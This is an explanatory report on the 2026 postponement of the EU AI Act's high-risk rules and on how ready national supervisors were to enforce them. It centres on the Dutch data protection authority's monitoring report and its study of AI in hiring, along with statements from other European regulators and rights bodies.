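# National supervisors' warnings about delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules in 2026, and how ready member states were to enforce them

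## The high-risk rules, the authorities that enforce them and the decision to delay

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and most AI software is subject to almost no duties. National authorities in the 27 member states do most of the enforcement.

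Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them. In March 2026 the two bodies that pass EU laws, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the national governments), each agreed a position in favour of delay. In the same weeks the Dutch data protection authority and other supervisory bodies warned that delay and a lack of powers and standards left risks from high-risk systems inadequately controlled. The delay became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Whether the warnings were right depends partly on what the rules require, who can enforce them, and which parts the legislators postponed.

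### What counts as high-risk

The Act sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk because they can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can be high-risk because of the area it is used in or the product it is part of.

Annex III of the Act lists the areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border management and justice. It covers software that sorts CVs for recruiters, software that scores exams, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, all of which are examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

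Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an assessment by an outside body. The Commission gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though it works in an Annex III area, because it poses no significant risk. The provider must then write down that assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted to drop the registration duty. The legislators kept it in a shorter form.

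The 2026 amendment narrowed the high-risk class for products. The final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), excludes AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

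### What providers and deployers must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- run a risk management process;
- train and test the system on data that meets quality criteria;
- write technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance;
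- design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it;
- reach an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- set up a quality management system and put the system through a conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements.

After the sale, the provider must also monitor how the system performs in use and report serious incidents to the authorities. For the maker of a CV sorter, the duties include checking the training data for bias before a recruiter uses the product and keeping a record of what it found.

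A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer screening applicants. Its duties are lighter than the provider's. Article 26 of the Act requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private ones, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The 2026 amendment lets them reuse relevant parts of any data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires of them.

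The Act states these requirements in general terms, so companies look to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The standards were late, which was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the rules.

### Who checks, before and after sale

*Enforcement of the AI Act*, another parliamentary note (Marcelin, 2026), distinguishes checks made before a system reaches the market from those made afterwards. Each member state needs at least one notifying authority for the earlier checks and at least one market surveillance authority for the later ones.

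The notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the Act's term for the organisations that examine AI systems. These bodies must be independent of the provider. Product certifiers already approved under laws such as the medical device rules can also assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the amendment's entry into force.

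The European Parliament and Council of the EU note in the amendment's recitals that, within Annex III, certification by an outside "notified body" currently concerns only biometric systems. Providers of the rest carry out the conformity assessment themselves. No independent body examines a CV sorter or a credit scoring tool before it goes on sale, so the market surveillance authority is the first outsider responsible for checking whether the provider complied with the law. The readiness of these authorities therefore matters more than it would under a licensing system.

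The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists what such an authority can do:

- obtain the provider's documentation, data sets and source code;
- monitor systems remotely;
- intervene when a system poses a risk or breaks the rules, and request corrective measures;
- propose joint investigations with the Commission;
- impose penalties.

Under Article 74 of the Act, the authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and has already found that tests and documents were not enough. The EU's general law on product surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets the authority carry out on-site inspections and have products withdrawn or recalled. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,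 whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the cap is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps.

Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ask the market surveillance authority for the documents that providers keep under the Act. The authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

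Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. A state with several market surveillance authorities also had to name one as the single point of contact for the public and the Commission. Many states missed the deadline. In March 2026, Marcelin counted eight contact points on the Commission's list, out of 27. A designated authority may still lack the staff to investigate. It may also lack the legal power to fine, because Article 99 leaves each member state to lay down its own rules on penalties.

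The arrangement has exceptions. A separate authority can supervise high-risk systems in financial institutions or law enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by EU institutions.

### What moved to the AI Office

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole charge of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is an application built with a model. Systems were mainly the responsibility of national authorities, but the AI Office already had powers over a system if the same company had developed both the system and its model.

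The 2026 amendment made this role exclusive and widened it. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, where one company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model;
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine that the EU has designated under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

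The first group has wide exceptions for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities remain responsible for these systems.

The AI Office's exclusive role is also limited to providers and to deployers in the same group as the provider. If a company develops a language model and sells a hiring assistant that runs on it, the AI Office supervises that company as a provider, while the national authority supervises any unrelated employer that uses the assistant. But if a start-up builds an assistant that does the same work on another company's model, the national authority supervises both the start-up and its customers.

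A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises cannot take up the case itself. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, and the Office has at most four months to announce whether it will act and, if not, why. A country without a working contact point has no regular way to send these requests.

Within its remit, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, some of which the European Parliament and Council of the EU spelled out in the amendment. Its officials can enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff. It can fine companies and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. The amendment also calls for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget procedure.

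### How the delay became law

Under the Act's original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, and member states had to designate authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before most of the authorities' work would begin. The rules for Annex III systems and most of the rest of the Act were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the two fixed start dates for the high-risk rules with dates that depended on when it confirmed that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available. According to Niestadt, the rules would start six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. Even without a confirmation, they would start by 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and by 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

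Business groups disagreed about how to set the start date for the high-risk rules. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted it to depend on standards and official guidance. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates and named the two that the Commission had intended as the latest possible start dates.

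The legislators also chose the fixed dates, starting with the Council. Its *Summary Record* (2026) shows that the member states' ambassadors in Brussels agreed a negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, with separate statements from Belgium, Germany and Greece. Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update* reported that the mandate set 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Five days later, on 18 March, the Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties backed the same dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for setting fixed dates. The full Parliament adopted the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial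 Intelligence Act*. From then on, neither institution supported the original date or the movable one.

The remaining dispute was mostly over the treatment of products. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over Annex I. They reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to the date on a Council press release cited by Spielwarenmesse, the Nuremberg toy fair. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) places the deal five days before the ambassadors approved it on 13 May, which would make the date 8 May.

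The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Support fell from 89% of participating members in March to 65% in June, and nearly all of the shift was to abstention. Both votes were on a whole package, which included a ban on "nudifier" apps as well as the delay, so neither result is a good measure of opinion on the delay alone.

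The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July. (The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the official text confirms the June date.) It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. That was six days before the original rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

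| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Designation of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General date of application, including most market surveillance provisions | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
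| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in operation per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement is therefore 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. Because the dates are fixed, the Annex III rules cannot start before December 2027 even if every standard is ready a year earlier. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless the legislators amend the Act a second time.

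For some systems, the delay's effect lasts longer than 16 months. Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same design. The original cut-off for the exemption was 2 August 2026. Now a CV sorter that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on the market indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline the amendment did not change.

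## The Dutch data protection authority's monitoring report

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), objected to the postponement while legislators were still negotiating it. Its objections appear in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the sixth edition of its half-yearly report on AI and simpler algorithms in Dutch society. Only a few of the report's nearly 60 pages are about the AI Act. Much of the rest is about chatbots, children's safety and risks to society as a whole, but there is also a long chapter on AI in hiring, one of the Annex III areas whose rules the amendment postponed.

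The report is dated February 2026, and the Dutch Senate appears to have had a copy on file by about 10 March. The AP announced it on 16 March, three days after the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate and two days before the Parliament's committees voted. According to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026), the AP urged the newly formed Dutch government to implement the Act faster. It also warned that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms and so may overlook their duties under the Act, which applies only to AI.

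The text of the report predates the March positions and responds to the Commission's original proposal, with its movable start dates.

The AP was not yet a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. It enforces EU privacy law and, since January 2023, has also coordinated Dutch supervision of algorithms and AI, which includes mapping the overall risks, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). It needed a Dutch implementing law to use the Act's powers, and the Netherlands did not have one.

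The cabinet set out its plans for supervision in a letter of 20 April 2026, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The cabinet planned ten market surveillance authorities, according to parliamentary questions on the website 1848. The letter's annex, the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), assigns the AP supervision of the banned practices, the transparency rules and most of the AI Act's Annex III areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. So the AP was judging the readiness of a system in which it expected to play a central part.

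### How the AP compiles and grades the report

The AP directorate that coordinates work on algorithms writes the report. It draws on the AP's supervisory network, desk research and conversations with Dutch and international organisations. The AP warns that its view is still incomplete in many areas and that the report may contain errors.

The report opens with an overview of how well the Netherlands controls the risks of AI and algorithms. The AP divides the subject into nine areas and grades each one "on course", "needs attention", "needs heightened attention" or "insufficient progress". It explains each grade in a sentence or two but gives no scores or thresholds. It notes that the spread of AI requires better control every year, so an area's grade may drop if its controls do not improve.

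| Area | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development and volatility of the technology | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |
| Development of the national AI ecosystem | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course |
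| Frameworks and powers for supervising AI systems | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Harmonised and usable standards | Needs heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Visibility of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and auditing in organisations | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |

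Four areas had the lowest grade in the winter, up from two in the summer. The two additions were supervisory powers and standards. Supervisory powers fell two grades, the largest change in the table. The AP explained that frameworks and powers were slow to arrive and that the proposed changes to the law brought uncertainty and risks. Standards fell one grade because suitable ones were still missing, despite earlier warnings about the slow pace. In its statement of 16 March, the AP named the same four areas as its concerns.

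The AP saw improvement only in the national AI ecosystem, citing investment, new initiatives and the planned Dutch "AI factory". In its view, the means to supervise AI were falling behind.

The AP had an interest in these grades, since it was asking for the powers and money it said were lacking. The two downgrades rest on facts that others can check: the Netherlands had no implementing law, and the standards were not ready. Otherwise, the grades are the informed judgement of a well-placed supervisor. They describe how well institutions had prepared, not how often AI systems harmed people. They also can't show the effect of the delay, because the AP assigned them months before the delay became law.

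### Why the AP wanted faster preparation

The AP called the lack of progress in implementing the AI Act worrying and saw it as one of the reasons for the Commission's proposal. It named three main causes of the lateness:

- the designation of supervisors;
- the funding of supervision;
- the standards and tools that organisations need in order to comply.

National governments are largely responsible for the first two. The AP wrote that many member states, including the Netherlands, had missed the deadlines for setting up supervision by a wide margin. Of the roughly ten standards the AP expected, only the one on quality management systems was far enough along for public consultation.

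The AP wanted supervisors and providers to speed up even if legislators postponed part of the Act. Dutch organisations already felt pressure to comply, and some had drawn up their own frameworks or started pilots. But they were unsure about basics such as how to classify their systems and organise responsibility internally, and what documentation the Act required.

The AP argued that work on these basics could and should go faster, and promised guidance, which it was preparing with the AI Office. This is reasonable, since a company can largely tell from Annex III whether its CV sorter is high-risk, without a technical standard. The AP also cited research by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that many people in sectors that use high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce the risks systematically.

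The AP called a delay undesirable because providers and deployers would feel less urgency to put safeguards in place. It also objected to the uncertainty about when the rules would start, which might slow adoption and innovation by companies and prevented the AP from organising its own supervision in time. It saw governments in Europe, the United States and China shifting their attention from safety to competitiveness, and warned that weakening or postponing EU digital laws would put people's rights at risk.

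In February the AP was still writing about a possible partial delay until mid-2027. The fixed dates have since removed much of that uncertainty.

The objection about urgency is harder to answer, because a later date gives a provider less reason to act now, even if the date is certain. But this objection is a prediction about incentives, and the AP gave no survey results or other figures to show that companies had slowed their preparations.

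### Requests to the new government

The AP made three recommendations to the new cabinet. The first was to set up the framework and powers for supervision quickly. The AP wanted the cabinet to give top priority to getting the implementing law through parliament and to secure permanent funding. It had no money yet to prepare for its new tasks in 2026 or to carry them out in later years, and it did not expect a decision until the second quarter of 2026.

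The AP said the missing law and money were already slowing supervisors' efforts to build capacity. Supervisors could not do enough to explain the rules to companies or to help settle at EU level how to interpret them. The Dutch regulatory sandbox, meant to help providers, could not start. The AP thought it unwise to invest in an AI factory without also investing in the supervision and compliance around it.

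The delay gave the government more time to solve these problems, but the AP's overall budget is being cut. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports from the national budget that the AP will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million (about 5%) less than in 2026. These figures cover the AP as a whole, so they do not show how much money is available for supervising AI.

The second recommendation concerned the government's own use of AI. The government's digital strategy of July 2025 calls for wider use of AI in public services. The AP wanted the cabinet to pay enough attention to fundamental rights as well, and to make sure officials at every level understand the systems they work with. It also criticised the strategy for neglecting people who struggle with digital services, including many older people and people on lower incomes.

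The third was to require public bodies to register their algorithms. The AP asked the cabinet to put this duty in the coalition agreement and said the previous government had missed two chances to make progress on it in the second half of 2025.

### Registration and incidents

The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms used in government, but registration is mostly voluntary, although plans to make it compulsory go back to 2022. When ministries inventoried their systems for the AI Act, they identified 370 algorithms. The register held 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in the summer of 2025 and 232 at the end of the year. If the two counts cover the same organisations, at least 138 were still missing. Many municipalities had not registered any algorithms.

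The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) also looked at what organisations chose to register. Almost 20% of the entries added or changed between June and December 2025 were for secure email or removing names from documents. Only 15% were for municipalities' core work in social services and care. Some organisations registered systems with serious consequences, such as one that the Child Care and Protection Board uses to predict whether young sex offenders will reoffend. The AP wanted public bodies to give priority to such systems because they influence decisions about people.

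The AP also wrote that incidents often stay hidden, that organisations learn too little from them and that preparations for future reporting duties were inadequate. To track trends, it relied on a news monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Reports about AI incidents and hazards had risen in number but fallen slightly as a share of all AI news. Synthetic media, child safety, cybercrime and fraud, and job disruption took up a growing share of these reports, while privacy, biometric data and health took up less.

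The AP acknowledged that media reports give an imperfect picture of what happens in practice. A CV sorter that wrongly ranks some applicants lower is unlikely to make the news, because the applicants rarely find out. The monitor is therefore weak evidence about many Annex III systems, whether its figures rise or fall.

The AP knows more where it can investigate under privacy law. In 2025 it examined the Dutch tax authority, which uses more than a hundred algorithmic selection models, for instance to pick tax returns for closer checks. For a large share of the selection criteria, officials had relied on general experience or not recorded their reasons. They had done privacy assessments for only a small share of the models. For some models, it was unclear whether a person took part in the decision.

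The AP asked the tax authority for a plan to make its models comply with the law and said it would monitor the work for several years. In November 2026, the AP reported that the tax authority fell short on ten of the twelve points it had checked. Algorithms and discrimination were among the problems, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026).

Some of these models may be too simple to count as AI under the Act, and the AP did not classify them as high-risk. Still, the investigation found problems that the register and the news monitor would not have revealed. It also shows that the AP could already act against some harmful uses of algorithms without the AI Act.

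### AI in hiring

The AP studied hiring in more depth than any other high-risk use. It followed the process from writing a vacancy to assessing candidates, and found a risk of bias at every stage. Software can affect someone's chances before they apply, because online platforms determine who sees which vacancy. CV screening tools can then reject applicants before any person has looked at their applications. The AP cited an audit in which scores changed with trivial details, such as a CV's file format or whether it linked to a LinkedIn profile.

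Small biases can add up across stages. If one group passes each of four stages at 90% of the rate of other applicants, its members get through the whole process at only about 66% of the others' rate, even though no single stage looks very unfair. The AP therefore wanted the procedure as a whole, as well as each tool, to be accurate and treat applicants equally.

The chapter's clearest Dutch example of discrimination comes from a section contributed by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the institute ruled on the algorithm that decides which Facebook users see which job advertisements. The algorithm disproportionately showed advertisements for stereotypically male jobs to men and for stereotypically female jobs to women. Meta, Facebook's parent company, could not justify the difference, and the institute found that the company had discriminated. The ruling is stronger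 evidence than the chapter's general warnings about biased data because it concerns the results of a system in use in the Netherlands.

#### Online assessments

Many employers use online games for the first screening of applicants, especially for jobs that require lower or intermediate vocational training. The software records how a candidate plays and turns this into a score for skills or potential. The AP found an employer that considered applicants for a bus driver job only if they had played a game of spotting fish and birds. The AP questioned whether such games measure anything relevant to the job, and noted that they can exclude people with disabilities, weak digital skills or a poor internet connection.

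A municipality used a game to sort candidates into high, medium and low fit. High and medium candidates went through to the next stage, while staff reviewed the low group before rejecting them. Candidates could do little about a score they disagreed with. The game's provider claimed that the traits it measured were innate and changed only slowly, so it expected playing again to change the score little or not at all.

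The AP also tested a commercial assessment tool itself by setting up a vacancy for a sales manager and inviting three fictional candidates. The four-part assessment covered verbal, numerical and inductive reasoning, and behaviour at work. The AP then compared what the candidates and the employer received.

| | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of report | 5 pages | 26 pages |
| Link to the vacancy | None | Scores for the skills the job required |
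| Overall result | Nine personality traits and a sentence on each ability test | A profile score and a ranking of all candidates |
| Explanation of the result | No explanation of the calculation or of how to object | No explanation of how each test affected the profile score |

One candidate's report showed an above-average score on cognitive skills and a mix of stronger and weaker traits, but contained no verdict on their suitability for the job. The employer's report on the same person showed a profile score of 53%. It also rated the candidate's ability to show understanding at two out of five, listed this as a pitfall and described the candidate as less likely to reach the required level.

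The employer also received incomplete information. The tool ranked candidates by profile score without a margin of error, so a recruiter could not tell whether a small difference between two people meant anything. The provider did explain that the score compared each candidate with a reference group. The AP noted that the score did not directly predict how suitable someone was for the job, although the ranking made it easy to read it that way.

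The test covered only one tool and used three invented people, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is. It does show that a candidate can complete an assessment without learning what the employer has learned about them, which makes a bad result hard to challenge. The AP did not test whether the tool was accurate or discriminatory.

#### What a supervisor would need

The AP explained why those questions are hard for a supervisor to answer. To check a tool for discrimination, a supervisor would have to run it at scale on both similar and different candidate profiles, with deeper access than employers and applicants have. Many providers sell only under contract, and some only to large organisations, such as those with more than 1,000 employees. A supervisor would therefore have to use its investigative powers separately for each system.

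The AP would also need to know which tools are in use. The AI Act will create an EU-wide list of high-risk systems on the market, but among the organisations that use them, only public bodies will have to register. Even with full powers, it would have trouble finding out which private employers in the Netherlands use which hiring tools. The AP wanted better registration of such systems inside and outside government.

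The AP planned to start from the provider's own conformity assessment. It asked providers to prepare to show that their systems help select the most suitable candidate, do not discriminate and produce results that candidates can understand. It expected these requirements to apply in 2026 or 2027. Under the amendment they will not apply until December 2027, so the AP cannot count on having a conformity assessment before then.

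Other rules apply to hiring tools in the meantime. EU privacy law prohibits fully automated decisions with serious consequences for people, such as automatic rejections, apart from strict exceptions. Applicants have a right to an explanation and to human review under certain conditions. Equal treatment law also applies, and the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in hiring since February 2025. The AP wrote that organisations should already be meeting the existing requirements on explanation, transparency and human review. For 2026, it planned to use its existing powers under the Digital Services Act to check whether Dutch job platforms explain how they rank vacancies and candidates.

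### Testimony in April and later warnings

The AP and the Dutch consumer and competition authority spoke on 29 April 2026 with two Dutch senators who were following the Commission's proposals as rapporteurs. By then, the Parliament and the Council had both adopted positions in favour of delay. *Verslag van de rapporteurs van de Eerste Kamer* (Fiers and Van de Sanden, 2026) summarises the conversation.

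Much of the AP's criticism was about procedure. It said that omnibus laws, which amend several rules at once, are meant for technical simplification, not for major changes that affect fundamental rights. Its examples, including a new definition of personal data, came mainly from a companion proposal on privacy and data law. The Commission had published a staff working document instead of a formal impact assessment, and the AP found it too general and superficial to serve as a substitute.

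The AP warned that amending the AI Act before it was fully in force could cause legal uncertainty and practical problems. It also opposed the proposal to drop organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and instead require governments and the Commission to encourage such knowledge. Once the Dutch implementing law gave it formal powers, the AP wanted to ask organisations how they were meeting the original duty. Fiers and Van de Sanden recorded no comment from the AP on postponing the high-risk rules, so the testimony adds little to the February report on that point.

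The AP continued to call for early preparation after the delay became law. In August 2026 it told certain organisations to prepare for the assessment that, from December 2027, they must carry out before using high-risk AI (Monterie, *AP waarschuwt*, 2026). In October it pointed to possible risks from debt collectors' growing use of algorithms and AI (Nieuws.nl, *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, 2026).

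## Statements by other supervisors and rights bodies

The AP spoke only for itself. National market surveillance authorities, designated or intended, apparently issued no joint warning in the first half of March 2026. The closest equivalent was a joint statement on 12 March, four days before the AP announced its report, from two European networks: Equinet, whose members are equality bodies, and ENNHRI, whose members are human rights institutions.

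On 20 January, the EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion warning about the Commission's proposal. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) summarised it for the legal journal eucrim on 3 March. Two German regulators had also commented on the AI Act in the preceding months, but neither publicly opposed the delay.

### Two German regulators

On 31 July 2025 Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, urged the German government to name its market surveillance authorities quickly. The EU deadline was two days away, and Germany had no law to implement the AI Act. In his office's press release, *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (HmbBfDI, 2025), Fuchs said companies and public bodies lacked an official contact for questions about the Act. He called this a disadvantage for Germany as a place to develop AI.

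Unlike Fuchs, the consumer federation vzbv mentioned harm to the public. It warned that without supervision companies could use AI to manipulate consumers or exploit their weaknesses, for example by analysing callers' voices in real time (Kroet, 2025, *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*). Fuchs made his appeal more than three months before the Commission proposed the delay, so it is evidence only of concern about readiness.

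HmbBfDI expected to receive some of the new powers. It read Article 74 of the Act as making data protection authorities responsible for supervising high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and justice. It was still unclear who would supervise AI elsewhere in the public sector, such as in schools. The office was already training staff to examine AI systems.

Five weeks later, Germany's state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) sharply criticised a draft law, partly because it would have given some of this work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks. In their *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), Meike Kamp of the Berlin authority said the draft would massively weaken fundamental rights.

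In January 2026, Klaus Müller, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, accepted that a delay could help with standards and make the Act easier to implement, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Regulation Needs Clarity, German Agency Urges*. But he also said that "clarity on the rules applying in Europe is crucial" if Europe wants to be a pioneer in AI. Some German technology companies feared that much of their business would count as high-risk. Müller replied that high-risk systems were a minority, and that most AI faced minimal requirements or only transparency duties.

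The article is an unsigned, second-hand account that quotes Müller only briefly, so his exact wording and emphasis are uncertain. It presents his remarks as an implicit warning against regulatory stagnation. The quoted words support a narrower reading, that a delay could be useful but companies needed to know soon which rules would apply.

The Bundesnetzagentur was only the government's intended authority at that point. It became Germany's market surveillance authority and single point of contact on 29 July 2026, when the German implementing law took effect (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

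A staff shortage may also have given the agency a reason to welcome more time, though Müller's reported remarks don't mention staffing. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported in August that the government planned no new posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, although the gap between its staff and the estimated need had become huge. The agency enforces several EU digital laws, so this doesn't show how many people it lacked for AI alone.

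### The data protection authorities on the delay

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, including the AP. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and use AI. The Commission formally asked both for advice on 25 November 2025, six days after publishing its proposal. Their reply, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), covers the parts of the proposal most relevant to personal data. The advice did not bind the legislators.

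The EDPB and EDPS did not reject the delay outright. The Commission had justified it by citing the late designation of authorities and certifiers and the lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. The two bodies accepted that some of these reasons were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control, but they were "sincerely concerned" about the effect on fundamental rights while AI was developing fast.

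They also thought the movable start date might undermine legal certainty. The AP shared this concern, which was resolved when fixed dates later replaced the movable one.

The two bodies had less success with their objection to the exemption for systems already on the market. They had opposed it in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, and now pointed out that a later start date would exempt more systems. The legislators kept the exemption, with the later cut-off. This may be the most lasting effect the two bodies identified, because the exemption will continue after the delay ends.

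The EDPB and EDPS also asked the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some of the high-risk duties, reasoning that the duties differ in nature. They gave transparency as an example but did not specify the provisions. The idea has some merit, since a provider can tell an employer what its CV sorter does, and where it is unreliable, without waiting for a European standard on accuracy. The legislators nevertheless postponed the high-risk duties together.

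If the delay went ahead, the two bodies wanted everyone involved, particularly the Commission, to keep it as short as possible. The fixed dates make this harder, because the rules can no longer take effect sooner if the standards are finished early.

The opinion contains little about how ready national supervisors were. The two bodies repeated the Commission's explanation that authorities were late, but they did not count the member states that had designated an authority or assess whether those authorities had enough staff.

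### The equality and human rights bodies on the delay

Equinet and ENNHRI took a firmer position. They based their statement on the experience of their members, more than 60 public authorities in over 40 European states, some of them outside the EU. These authorities handle complaints, advise governments and in some cases bring legal proceedings over discrimination.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights sent the statement to two Dutch senators on 13 March, ahead of a meeting with the government about the Dutch negotiating position. The same senators spoke with the AP in April. The institute's message, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), has the full statement attached.

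The networks wanted the high-risk rules to apply "preferably by the original 2 August 2026 deadline" and with minimal delay in any event. They challenged the Commission's reasons directly:

- Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the legal duties exist without them.
- The Commission could have issued common specifications, which are technical rules of its own for cases where standards are missing.
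- Late authorities may weaken enforcement, but this does not justify postponing the safeguards themselves.
- A delay creates legal uncertainty and puts companies that have already prepared at a disadvantage.

The argument about late authorities matters most for judging the delay. A duty to check training data for bias can influence providers before any authority is ready to inspect them, for example because customers ask for proof that a product is lawful. Postponing the duty removes that pressure. The networks gave no evidence of how strong the effect would be.

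The argument about standards is legally correct, but in practice a provider without a standard must work out for itself what an "adequate" level of accuracy means, and an authority may later disagree. Common specifications could have helped, but the networks did not show that the Commission could have written them by August 2026.

They also warned that a delay would let high-risk systems operate "for years without fundamental safety and rights protections". This is overstated, because privacy law, equal treatment law and the AI Act's own bans continued to apply, and AI in medical devices and similar products still had to meet existing product rules. The postponement also lasts at most 16 months, except for the exempted older systems.

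In the same statement, the networks also opposed part of the companion proposal on data law, which would reword the privacy rule on fully automated decisions. They feared the new wording would make such decisions look generally permissible in contracts for jobs, housing or loans. Job applicants whom software rejects before December 2027 depend on this rule for protection.

At least some business advisers told companies that had prepared early to carry on. *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026), a guide to the amendment from the Bavarian business association vbw, told members that they would still need to act, but at a later date. This advice doesn't show how many companies kept preparing.

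### Registration and relief for smaller companies

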